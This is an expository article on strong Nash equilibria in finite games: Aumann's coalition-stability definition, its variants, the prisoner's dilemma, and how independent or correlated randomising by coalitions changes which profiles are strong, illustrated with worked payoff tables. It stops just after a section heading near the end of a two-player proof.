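# Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies: when an outcome of a finite game is stable against coalitions

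## Games, coalitions and the definition of strong Nash equilibrium

A strong Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together while the other players keep theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1959, in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*. It strengthens the Nash equilibrium, which only rules out gains by players who change strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but many have no strong one. The difference matters when people can talk before they act, as committee members usually do before a vote.

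### Finite games and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, a finite set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$, and a numerical payoff $u_i(a)$ to each player for every combination of actions $a$. The payoff measures how much the player values the result. A player who picks one action with certainty uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over the actions in $A_i$, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. A strategy profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists one strategy for each player.

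In the standard theory players randomise independently, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. Player $i$'s expected payoff is then

$$u_i(x) = \sum_{a} u_i(a)\, x_1(a_1) \cdots x_n(a_n).$$

If only player $i$ changes strategy, this expression is linear in $x_i$, because it is a weighted average of the payoffs from $i$'s individual actions. If two players change strategy at once, the expression contains products of their probabilities and is no longer linear, which causes much of the difficulty with coalitions.

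A profile $x$ is a Nash equilibrium if $u_i(x) \ge u_i(y_i, x_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $y_i$, where $x_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions and cannot exceed the largest of them, so it is enough to check switches to single actions. Putting probability on a worse action would lower the average, so at equilibrium every action in a player's support earns the same expected payoff, and no action outside it earns more. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave this as a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibrium, and Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, use its usual name, the indifference principle. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match,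 the other if they differ. At equilibrium each shows heads half the time, which leaves the opponent indifferent between heads and tails.

Nash's theorem is that every finite game has an equilibrium, provided players may use mixed strategies. The 1951 proof starts from an arbitrary profile $x$ and computes, for each action $\alpha$ of each player, how much more it would earn than the player's current strategy: $\varphi_{i\alpha}(x) = \max(0,\ u_i(\alpha, x_{-i}) - u_i(x))$. It then shifts probability towards the actions that do better:

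$$x_i'(\alpha) = \frac{x_i(\alpha) + \varphi_{i\alpha}(x)}{1 + \sum_\beta \varphi_{i\beta}(x)}.$$

This rule is a continuous map from the set of profiles into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. In that profile, each player has an action in the support of their strategy that earns no more than their average payoff. The $\varphi$ of this action is zero, so its probability stays the same only if the denominator equals 1. This means that no action of that player does better than the current strategy, so the profile is an equilibrium.

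Nash described his theory as "based on the absence of coalitions", with each participant acting without collaboration or communication.

### Aumann's definition

Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions*, use an example to show that a Nash equilibrium can be unstable when players communicate. Three pirates have 300 coins to share, and each either cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they get 150 coins each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each pirate gets 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone defector still gets 100, but any two pirates can do better by defecting together.

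A coalition is any non-empty set $S$ of players, including a single player and the set of all players. In a joint deviation the members of $S$ switch to new strategies $y_S$ while everyone outside keeps to the original ones, $x_{-S}$. As Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restated the 1959 definition, a profile is a strong equilibrium if no coalition has a joint deviation that raises the payoff of all its members. In symbols, $x$ is a strong Nash equilibrium if

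$$\text{for every coalition } S \text{ and every } y_S \text{ there is some } i \in S \text{ with } u_i(x) \ge u_i(y_S, x_{-S}).$$

A single member who fails to gain is enough to rule a deviation out.

The pirates' game has a strong equilibrium, in which all three defect. A pirate who alone switches to cooperating drops from 100 coins to nothing. If two pirates change their play, the third, still defecting, gets either 100 or 150, so the pair has at most 200 to divide and cannot both get more than 100. All three together can never share more than 300, so they cannot all gain either. Universal defection is therefore stable against every coalition, while universal cooperation is not, although both give everyone 100 coins. Whether an equilibrium is strong depends on what the players outside a deviating coalition are doing, not just on the equilibrium payoffs.

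Aumann's 1959 paper studied the "supergame", in which the same players play one game infinitely often and care about their average payoff. He intended strong equilibrium to describe a steady state of this repeated play, and his main theorem matched the strong equilibria of the supergame with the "acceptable" outcomes of the single game. Most later work applies the definition to games played once.

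An outcome is weakly Pareto efficient for a group if no available alternative makes everyone in the group strictly better off. It is strictly Pareto efficient if no alternative makes some members better off and none worse off, which is a harder condition to satisfy. Braggion and colleagues define a strong Nash equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium that is weakly Pareto efficient for every coalition. This is equivalent to Aumann's definition. For coalitions of one, Aumann's condition is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. For a larger coalition $S$, it requires that, with the outsiders at $x_{-S}$, no choice of $y_S$ makes all of $S$ strictly better off, which is weak Pareto efficiency for $S$.

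When a game has three or more players, the words "for every coalition" cannot be weakened to "for all players together". Universal cooperation among the three pirates is a Nash equilibrium, and it is efficient for the group because the treasure never exceeds 300 coins. It is still not a strong Nash equilibrium, because two pirates can gain by deviating together.

### Strong, super strong and k-strong

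Two variants of the definition are common in the literature. A super strong Nash equilibrium also rules out deviations that help some members of the coalition and harm none, so it requires strict Pareto efficiency for every coalition. A k-strong Nash equilibrium must be stable only against coalitions of at most $k$ players, so it is a Nash equilibrium when $k = 1$ and a strong Nash equilibrium when $k = n$. In the following two-player game, the players earn something only if they choose the same action. The row player's payoff is listed first.

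| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

All three matching pairs are Nash equilibria. (A, A) is 1-strong but not 2-strong, because both players gain by moving together to (B, B). (B, B) is strong because the row player already has the highest payoff in the table and so cannot strictly gain from any move. (C, C) is super strong, but (B, B) is not, because moving from (B, B) to (C, C) helps the column player without lowering the row player's payoff.

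With three or more players, a coalition can have more than one member but fewer than $n$. Suppose each of three people may pay 10 coins into a scheme that returns 4 coins to each of the three for every payment made. One person paying alone loses 6, two lose 2 each, and three gain 2 each. So the profile in which nobody pays is 2-strong but not 3-strong.

The difference between strong and super strong equilibria also appears in games not designed to show it. In *Strong Price of Anarchy*, Andelman, Feldman and Mansour study games in which each player chooses a machine for their job and wants that machine's total load to be low. These games always have a strong equilibrium in pure strategies if coalitions also deviate in pure strategies. But with three jobs of size 1 and two identical machines, no pure equilibrium is super strong. In any pure equilibrium, two jobs share a machine and the third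 is alone. If one of the two moves to the other machine, it still faces a load of 2, while the job it left behind now faces a load of 1. Whether a player would move for no gain depends on their motives, but Aumann's definition only counts deviations in which every member of the coalition gains.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game with no strong equilibrium. The payoffs here are from *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2013).

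| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who cooperates with positive probability would therefore gain by always defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, in mixed as well as pure strategies. But if both players switch to cooperating, each gets 3 instead of 1, so mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium. Since every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, the game has no strong equilibrium in pure or mixed strategies.

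The other three cells of the table are all weakly Pareto efficient, but in each of them at least one player wants to defect. The textbook chapter *Alternative Concepts* points out that mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates alone does strictly worse. It still isn't a strong Nash equilibrium, because both players gain if they deviate together.

### Why Nash's proof does not extend to coalitions

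Nash's argument fails when coalitions take the place of players. The failure is easiest to see in the version of the argument in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), which maps each profile to the set of profiles in which every player makes a best reply to it. That set is convex, because a mixture of two best replies is again a best reply, and the map's graph is closed, because payoffs are continuous. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a profile that belongs to its own set of best replies.

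A coalition's set of weakly efficient strategy profiles need not be convex. In the three-by-three game above, (B, B) and (C, C) are both weakly efficient for the pair. Their midpoint is the profile in which each player independently picks B or C with probability one half. The players then choose different strategies half the time, and their expected payoffs are 1 and 1.25, worse for both than (B, B).

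A more basic obstacle is that the same player belongs to several coalitions, whose requirements can conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, stability against individual deviations requires each player to defect, while stability against the pair requires that they not both defect. No profile meets both conditions, so there is no set of "replies that suit every coalition" to apply a fixed-point theorem to.

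Laraki (2014), in *Coalitional Nash Equilibria*, gives a condition that restores existence. Roughly, no profile may be an average of profiles that coalitions could reach from it by profitable deviations. If only single players can deviate, finite games with mixed strategies always satisfy this condition. Payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, so a strategy cannot be the average of strategies that all give that player a higher payoff. With larger coalitions the condition is restrictive, and it is related to "balancedness", an assumption from earlier existence proofs for strong equilibria.

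The prisoner's dilemma violates it. If both players cooperate with probability ½, each has an expected payoff of 2.25. Either player can raise their own expected payoff to 3 by defecting alone, or both can get 3 by cooperating for certain. These three deviations lead to the pairs of cooperation probabilities (0, ½), (½, 0) and (1, 1), whose average is the starting point (½, ½).

### How much communication the concept assumes

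Braggion and colleagues report the common complaint that strong equilibrium is too demanding because it allows unlimited private communication among the players. Any group can agree on a plan and carry it out without the other players knowing, which is unrealistic in many settings. One response is k-strong equilibrium, which limits coalition size because often only small coalitions can form. Laraki instead fixes in advance which coalitions may deviate, since some groups, such as the extreme left and the extreme right, are unlikely to coordinate.

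Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, object that the definition of strong Nash equilibrium counts deviations that would not last. Two prisoners who agree to cooperate each have a reason to break the agreement at once, so it is unclear why that agreement should count against mutual defection. The coalition-proof equilibrium of Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, excludes such deviations.

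Andelman and colleagues defend the concept as "a very robust notion" when a strong equilibrium exists, while conceding that most games have none even in mixed strategies. Their defence seems right, and the complaint about communication matters mostly when a profile is not strong, because little follows from that until one knows whether the coalition that could upset the profile is able to form. An analyst who finds a strong profile need not ask who might talk to whom, since no joint plan would benefit everyone taking part.

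That holds only for the kinds of plan the definition allows, which differ between papers. Andelman and colleagues observe that most work on strong equilibrium had considered only pure strategies and pure deviations. Considering only pure deviations makes no difference for a single player, by the averaging argument above, but it matters for a coalition because every member has to gain, and randomising may give them all an expected gain when no fixed joint action does. Gatti and colleagues accordingly let coalition members use mixed strategies, each randomising independently. Aumann went further in the cooperative version of the theory, where the players outside a coalition must be ready for correlated strategies, in which members tie their actions to a common random signal.

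A common signal lets players coordinate their random choices in ways that separate signals do not. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, two players win if their coins and a third player's all match. If the two act on one shared toss, they can always show the same face without the third player being able to predict which. With separate fair tosses, they agree only half the time. People who can meet to plan a deviation can presumably also agree to toss a coin, but whether Aumann's formula allows this depends on whether $y_S$ is defined to let a deviating coalition randomise and its members share the coin.

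## How randomising by a coalition can break a strong equilibrium

A player acting alone can never break a Nash equilibrium by randomising, because a mixed strategy only averages the payoffs of its actions, but a coalition sometimes can. Even if every fixed joint action leaves some member no better off than at equilibrium, that member may differ from one joint action to another. If one joint action is very good for Ann and bad for Bob, and another is the reverse, a lottery between the two can raise both their expected payoffs above their equilibrium levels.

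Aumann gave an early example in 1960. Player 1 either stops the game or lets player 2 choose between two lopsided outcomes.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **Stop** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

(Stop, Right) is a Nash equilibrium with payoffs of 2 and 1, and no cell of the table is better for both players. But if player 1 continues and player 2 tosses a fair coin between Left and Right, each has an expected payoff of 3. Aumann noted that randomising has an unusual purpose here, which is "to achieve a payoff not provided in the matrix" rather than to keep the opponent guessing, as in matching pennies. Player 2 has nothing to hide, so if the two played repeatedly, player 2 could openly alternate between Left and Right with the same average result.

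### Three kinds of joint deviation

Whether an equilibrium counts as strong can therefore depend on what a deviating coalition $S$ may do. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games*, give a separate definition of strong equilibrium for each of three possibilities:

- In a pure joint deviation, each member picks one action for certain. The coalition chooses a single combination of actions, $a_S$.
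- With independent randomising, each member $i$ picks a probability distribution $y_i$ over their own actions. The probability of a combination $a_S$ is the product of the members' separate probabilities.
- With correlated randomising, the coalition picks any probability distribution $p$ over combinations $a_S$, and a shared random signal tells the members which one to play.

In all three cases the players outside $S$ keep to $x_{-S}$, and any randomising they do is independent of the coalition's. A fixed combination is a special case of independent randomising, which is a special case of correlated randomising. So a profile that withstands correlated deviations also withstands independent ones, and a profile that withstands independent deviations also withstands pure ones, but neither converse holds.

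If only one member of the coalition randomises, as in Aumann's example, a shared signal makes no difference, because there is no second random choice to correlate with the first. Correlation matters when two or more members have to coordinate their random choices.

### A game in which separate coins are enough

Gatti and colleagues give two three-by-three games that separate the three kinds of deviation. In the first, their Example 3.1, which we call the mixing game, the players share a modest payoff if both choose C, and one of them takes everything if both avoid C.

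| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(C, C) is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone drops from 1 to 0. It also withstands every pure joint deviation, because no cell gives both players more than 1. But if each player independently chooses A or B with equal probability, the four cells in the top left corner are equally likely. Two give payoffs of (5, 0) and two give (0, 5), so each player's expected payoff is 2.5. This is more than the 1 each gets at (C, C), so (C, C) is not a strong equilibrium when coalitions may randomise.

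The half-half profile is a strong equilibrium. Against an opponent who mixes equally between A and B, a player earns 2.5 from A, 2.5 from B and nothing from C, so neither gains by deviating alone. They also cannot both gain by deviating together, whether they randomise independently or correlate their choices, because the payoffs in a cell never add up to more than 5. The four payoff pairs in the profile's support lie on a straight line, which Braggion and colleagues prove is necessary for any two-player strong equilibrium in which players randomise.

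The game has one more Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses A and B with probability 1/7 each and C with probability 5/7. It is not strong, because each player's expected payoff is only 5/7 and both would gain by moving together to (C, C).

In the mixing game one coin would do, since the row player could choose A for certain while the column player mixes. An example in *Pay or Play* (2013) needs both players to randomise. A player can pay, at a cost of $2 + \varepsilon$, or play, which costs 1 if the other pays and 2 if both play. Playing is cheaper whatever the other does, so both play and each bears a cost of 2. No fixed joint action lowers both costs, because anyone who pays bears more than 2. But if each pays with probability one half, each has an expected cost of

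$$\tfrac12(2+\varepsilon) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 2\right) = \tfrac74 + \tfrac12\varepsilon,$$

which is below 2 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. A shared coin that decides who pays would lower the expected cost further, to $\tfrac32 + \tfrac12\varepsilon$, because the players would never both play or both pay.

### A game in which only a shared coin works

In the second game from Gatti and colleagues, their Example 3.2, the players cannot break the strong equilibrium by randomising separately. The number $\rho$ is positive and very small. We call this the coin game because the outcome depends on whether the players can share a coin.

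| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, ρ |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, ρ |
| **C** | ρ, 0 | ρ, 0 | 2, 2 |

(C, C) is the only Nash equilibrium. The column player always gets 0 from A and at least $\rho$ from C, so never chooses A. For the same reason, the row player never chooses B. Because the column player avoids A, the row player gets nothing from A and therefore chooses C. The column player's best reply to C is also C. The small payoff $\rho$ rules out other equilibria, such as (A, A), which would be an equilibrium if $\rho$ were zero.

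No cell pays both players more than 2, so (C, C) withstands joint deviations in pure strategies. An even lottery over the two lopsided outcomes, (A, A) and (B, B), would give each player 2.5 on average, but the players cannot produce that lottery by randomising independently. If each mixes equally between A and B, they land on (A, A) a quarter of the time, on (B, B) a quarter of the time, and on a cell that pays nothing the other half. Each then expects 1.25, which is less than the 2 from (C, C).

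Other probabilities do no better. Gatti and colleagues show this with a plot of the payoffs that independent randomising can reach, and there is also a short proof. Write $\alpha^2$, $\beta^2$ and $\gamma^2$ for the probabilities of (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C). When the players randomise independently, each of these is a product of one probability from each player, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $\alpha + \beta + \gamma \le 1$. Suppose $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$, so that $\gamma \le 1 - 2\alpha$. Leaving $\rho$ aside, the row player's expected payoff is

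$$5\alpha^2 + 2\gamma^2 \;\le\; 5\alpha^2 + 2(1-2\alpha)^2 .$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and ½, the right-hand side is largest at $\alpha = 0$, where it equals 2, so the row player cannot gain. If $\beta$ is the smaller number, the column player cannot gain. Including $\rho$ does not change this if $\rho \le 0.75$. So (C, C) is a strong Nash equilibrium when coalition members randomise independently.

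Gatti and colleagues do not consider shared coins, so the following calculation is added here. Suppose the players toss one fair coin and both choose A on heads and B on tails. They get (5, 0) half the time and (0, 5) half the time, and never land on a cell where both get nothing. Each player's expected payoff is 2.5, which is more than the 2 each gets at (C, C), so (C, C) does not withstand correlated deviations. Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and (C, C) is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, so the game has a strong equilibrium if coalition members must randomise independently but none if they can share a coin.

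The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions for a range of payoffs at (C, C), not just the one used here. If (C, C) gave each player $v$, and again leaving $\rho$ aside, a shared coin would upset it whenever $v$ was below 2.5, while separate coins would do so only if $v$ was below 1.25.

### The weights test for correlated deviations

A coalition can choose from infinitely many lotteries, but we can determine whether any of them is profitable by checking a finite set of inequalities, one for each pure joint action.

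Let $x$ be a profile and $S$ a coalition. If the coalition plays the combination $a_S$ while the other players keep to $x$, member $i$ gains $g_i(a_S) = u_i(a_S, x_{-S}) - u_i(x)$, which may be negative. Consider a two-player zero-sum game in which the coalition, acting as one player, picks $a_S$, an opponent names a member $i$ without seeing that choice, and the coalition wins $g_i(a_S)$. If the coalition uses a lottery $p$ over combinations, the opponent does best by naming the member with the smallest expected gain. The coalition therefore has a lottery that benefits every member exactly when it can guarantee itself a positive expected amount in this game.

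Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other side can hold it. The opponent's mixed strategies are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ on the members, summing to 1. So

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{i \in S}\ \sum_{a_S} p(a_S)\, g_i(a_S) \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\ \max_{a_S}\ \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i\, g_i(a_S).$$

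The left-hand side is positive if and only if a profitable lottery exists. The right-hand side is zero or less if and only if some weights make the weighted gain zero or less for every combination. The coalition therefore has no profitable lottery exactly when there are non-negative weights, summing to 1, with

$$\sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i\, u_i(a_S, x_{-S}) \;\le\; \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i\, u_i(x) \quad \text{for every pure joint action } a_S.$$

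If such weights exist, no lottery can benefit every member of the coalition. A lottery that did would raise the weighted sum, which is impossible because a lottery only averages values that are no higher than the equilibrium's. The converse, that suitable weights exist whenever no lottery is profitable, follows from the minimax theorem. Aumann used a closely related argument in 1960 to show how the remaining players can punish a deviating group. He separated the payoffs a coalition can reach from those that would benefit all its members.

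For the pair of players in the mixing game, the right-hand side of the inequality at (C, C) is 1, because both players earn 1 and the weights sum to 1. The cell (5, 0) requires $5\lambda_1 \le 1$ and the cell (0, 5) requires $5\lambda_2 \le 1$, so each weight is at most 0.2 and their sum is at most 0.4. In the coin game the right-hand side is 2, so each weight can be as large as 0.4, but their sum is still at most 0.8. Both equilibria therefore fail, because the weights cannot sum to 1. The half-half equilibrium of the mixing game gives each player 2.5, so each weight can be as large as 0.5, and equal weights satisfy the inequality exactly.

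A profile is strong against correlated deviations if every coalition passes the test, and different coalitions may need different weights. For a coalition of one, the only possible weight is 1, so the test reduces to the ordinary Nash condition. A coalition that fails the test never needs a complicated lottery, because in a zero-sum game like the imaginary one, it has an optimal strategy that uses no more combinations than it has members. Two players therefore need at most a single coin, possibly biased.

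The coin gives a coalition some of the benefits of side payments. At (A, A) in the coin game, the row player gets 5 and the column player gets nothing, but they could split the 5 if payoffs were money. A coin that favours each of them half the time has the same effect on average. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that members can redistribute their gains, and so consider a coalition's average gain. This average is linear in the lottery's probabilities, so some fixed joint action always does at least as well as any lottery.

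When side payments are possible, an equilibrium must pass the weights test with equal weights. A coin gives a coalition less power than side payments do, because it needs outcomes that favour each side. If (B, B) in the coin game gave both players 0, the pair could still raise its total from 4 to 5 by moving to (A, A), but no lottery would give the column player more than 2, so the equilibrium would pass with all the weight on the column player.

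### Why independent randomising has no such test

The weights test assumes that the coalition can choose any probabilities for its joint actions. The set of payoffs it can reach is then convex, meaning that it contains every average of its points. If the players randomise independently, the probability of each joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, and the set need not be convex. In the coin game, players who randomise independently can reach (5, 0) and (0, 5) but not the midpoint (2.5, 2.5). If they mix only between A and B, their best payoffs lie on a curve that bends below the straight line between those two points and passes through (1.25, 1.25).

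If some weights pass the test, the outcome is still stable against independent deviations, since these are a special case of correlated ones. But if no weights pass, it no longer follows that the coalition can gain. In the coin game, no weights pass for (C, C), yet it is stable against independent deviations. The two sides of the minimax equation are then unequal in the imaginary zero-sum game. By randomising independently, the coalition can guarantee itself a gain of at most 0, while the opponent cannot keep the weighted gain below 0.5.

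The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints, have the opposite defect. Braggion and colleagues apply them to mixed strategies. For the coalition of all players, they amount to a weaker version of the weights test, in which no member can raise the weighted sum by changing their own action while the others stay put. Every profile that is weakly efficient under independent randomising satisfies this for some weights, but so do some profiles that are not weakly efficient, because the condition covers only one player's change at a time. At (C, C) in the mixing game, if one player changes action alone, both payoffs fall from 1 to 0, so the condition holds for any weights. Yet both players do better at the half-half profile, which they can reach only by both leaving C.

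Gatti and colleagues also use the coin game to show that comparing total payoffs across the cells is not a reliable test. The total is 5 at (A, A) and only 4 at (C, C), yet no independent deviation from (C, C) benefits both players. They leave open whether any finite list of conditions could describe strong equilibrium under independent randomising, but they give an algorithm that checks a given profile and is efficient if the number of players is fixed.

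### Which deviations to allow

Published definitions differ on whether and how a deviating coalition may randomise, and papers don't always point this out. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) and *The Strong Price of Anarchy of Linear Bottleneck Congestion Games* define strong Nash equilibrium with pure deviations. Both Gatti and colleagues and Braggion and colleagues let each member randomise independently. Moreno and Wooders allow correlated deviations, as do Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz in their strictest definition.

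Harks, Klimm and Möhring argue for considering only pure strategies on the grounds that mixed and correlated strategies have no meaningful physical interpretation in many games that arise in practice. Andelman and colleagues report another reason, which is that strong equilibria are already rare and allowing mixed deviations would make them rarer. This second reason is one of convenience, since the players could still randomise.

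The job-scheduling games of Andelman and colleagues always have a strong equilibrium when coalitions can deviate only to pure strategies. If coalitions can also use mixed strategies, games with at least five identical machines and more than three times as many identical jobs as machines have no strong equilibrium.

When three equal jobs are split between two machines, two of them share a machine and each faces a load of 2. If one of these two moves, its own load stays at 2 and only the job left behind gains. This pure deviation does not break a strong equilibrium, because every member of the coalition must gain. But if the two toss a coin to decide who moves, each faces an expected load of 1.5. Even without a shared coin, each could move independently with probability ¼, which gives an expected load of 1.875. Both jobs then gain in expectation, so the equilibrium is not strong when coalitions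 can randomise.

Pure deviations have the advantage that checking them requires knowing only how each player ranks the outcomes. With lotteries the sizes of the payoffs matter too, because they determine whether an even chance of 5 or 0 is better than 2 for certain. Suppose the numbers in the coin game were sums of money, and each player valued a sum at its square root. The shared coin would then be worth about 1.12 to each player and (C, C) about 1.41, so the equilibrium would survive. In the mixing game, tossing the coins would still be better for the players, at about 1.12 against 1.

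Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz justify correlated deviations by arguing that players who can agree on a joint plan can also toss a coin together. They may not need a coin. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for one. If both enter, each loses 2. If only one enters, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. It is a Nash equilibrium for each firm to enter with probability ½, which gives each an expected payoff of −½.

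Now suppose that the firms first make simultaneous announcements, each announcing "enter" with probability ¾ and "stay out" with probability ¼. If the announcements differ, both firms act on them. Otherwise, each enters with probability ½ as before. Each firm's expected payoff rises to −5/16. The mixed equilibrium was never strong, since both firms would do better if both stayed out, but the example shows that talk alone can correlate players' actions.

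Independent randomising is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend as a description of behaviour. It follows from applying Aumann's formula directly to mixed strategies, though it assumes that a coalition can agree on exact probabilities but not on using a shared coin. Correlated deviations are the better assumption for players who can talk before they act, unless lotteries have no sensible meaning in the game. Aumann's definition counts a correlated deviation even if a member would gain by abandoning the plan once the coin has landed. In the coin game, for example, the column player is supposed to choose A after heads and get nothing, though C would give a payoff of $\rho$.

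If coalitions can use a shared random device, all the players could also use one in their original agreement. This leads to further definitions of strong equilibrium, which Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, classify by whether coalitions plan before or after the device's signals arrive, and by whether they may use a new random device.

Suppose the players of the coin game agree from the start to follow a fair coin between (A, A) and (B, B). Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz assume that deviators cannot see the signals, so the row player could only switch to a fixed strategy. The best of these, always choosing A, earns the same 2.5. The same is true of the column player, and the two cannot both get more than 2.5 by deviating together, so the agreement is stable. Moreno and Wooders let a deviator's plan depend on the signal. The row player can then choose A when the coin selects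 (A, A) and C when it selects (B, B), gaining $\rho$ half the time, so the agreement is not stable. Because the agreement itself may be random, a game can have a stable agreement of this sort without having a strong Nash equilibrium, and Bachrach and colleagues point out that neither concept contains the other.

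## Two-player games: strong equilibria in which players randomise

In the half-half equilibrium of the mixing game, the players always land on (5, 0) or (0, 5), so their payoffs add up to 5. This is an instance of a theorem that Braggion and colleagues published in 2020, with Bernhard von Stengel as a fifth author. In any strong Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, the payoff pairs in the support, meaning the cells that the players reach with positive probability, lie on one straight line. If both players use pure strategies, there is only one such cell, so the theorem only restricts equilibria in which someone randomises.

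The line usually slopes downwards, so that whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. It can also be horizontal or vertical, which means that one player gets the same payoff in every cell of the support. It cannot slope upwards, because both players would then gain by moving to its upper end. (In the 2015 preprint, Braggion and colleagues call the slope "non-strictly negative" in one place and "non-strictly positive" in another. Their proof gives a line that slopes downwards or is horizontal or vertical.)

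The line can be horizontal. Suppose the row player has only one action, and the column player chooses between outcomes that pay (0, 1) and (2, 1). Choosing by coin toss is a strong equilibrium, because the column player gets 1 either way and so can never strictly gain. It is not a super strong equilibrium, because always choosing the second outcome would help the row player without hurting the column player. Braggion and colleagues show that the line must slope strictly downwards for super strong equilibria.

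### Neither player's choice affects the expected payoffs

To start the proof, we discard every action outside the supports. This leaves fewer possible deviations, so the equilibrium is still strong in the smaller game. In row $i$ and column $j$, the row player's payoff is $a_{ij}$ and the column player's is $b_{ij}$. The equilibrium probabilities, $p_i$ for row $i$ and $q_j$ for column $j$, are now all positive. Subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs does not change which deviations benefit that player, so we can set both equilibrium payoffs to zero. A joint deviation is then profitable if it gives both players a positive expected payoff.

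By the indifference principle, every row earns the row player the same against $q$, and every column earns the column player the same against $p$:

$$\sum_j q_j a_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for every row } i, \qquad \sum_i p_i b_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for every column } j.$$

So far this is true of any mixed Nash equilibrium. Efficiency for the pair comes in through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the weaker version of the weights test from the previous section. There are weights $\lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0$, not both zero, such that neither player can raise the weighted sum $\lambda_1 u_1 + \lambda_2 u_2$ by changing action alone. As with indifference, the weighted sum must therefore be the same for all the actions in a player's support. For the row player, this means that there is a constant $c$ with

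$$\lambda_1 \sum_j q_j a_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_j q_j b_{ij} = c \quad \text{for every row } i.$$

The first sum is zero by indifference. Averaging the equation over the rows with the probabilities $p_i$ gives $\lambda_2$ times the column player's equilibrium payoff, which is also zero, so $c = 0$. If $\lambda_2$ is positive, it follows that the column player's expected payoff against $q$ is zero in every row. By the same reasoning, if $\lambda_1$ is positive, the row player's expected payoff against $p$ is zero in every column. Writing $z_{ij} = (a_{ij}, b_{ij})$ for the payoff pair in a cell, when both weights are positive we have

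$$\sum_j q_j z_{ij} = (0,0) \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i p_i z_{ij} = (0,0) \ \text{ for every } j.$$

In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between their own actions, but the opponent usually cares which one they choose. In a strong mixed equilibrium, the opponent is indifferent too.

### When one of the weights is zero

If $\lambda_2$ is zero, the conditions no longer guarantee that the column player is indifferent between the rows. Suppose the column player's expected payoff differs from row to row. These payoffs average to zero, so the column player expects more than zero in some row $r$. The row player can switch to $r$ without lowering their own payoff.

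The row player's payoffs in $r$ also average to zero, so if they are not all zero, some are positive and some negative. The column player can then move a little probability from a column where the row player's payoff is negative to one where it is positive. The row player gains, and if the shift is small enough, the column player still expects more than zero. Both players would gain, which cannot happen at a strong equilibrium, so the row player's payoffs in $r$ must all be zero.

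Suppose the row player has a non-zero payoff in another row $s$. Then $s$ also contains both a positive and a negative payoff for the row player. The row player can play $r$ most of the time and $s$ occasionally, while the column player shifts a little probability towards a column where the row player's payoff in $s$ is positive. Row $r$ still gives the row player zero, so the row player gains from $s$, while the column player still gains from $r$. Both would again gain, so the row player's payoffs must be zero in every cell.

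With the row player's payoff on the horizontal axis, all the outcomes therefore lie on a vertical line. Exchanging the players' roles gives a horizontal line.

This argument uses only the indifference principle and the fact that no joint deviation benefits both players, so it can replace the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. An indifferent player can change strategy to raise the other player's payoff without lowering their own. The other player can then give back part of that gain by slightly changing their own probabilities. Both players can always gain this way unless the first change doesn't raise the other player's payoff or the other player has no way to raise the first player's payoff in return.

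### From zero averages to a straight line

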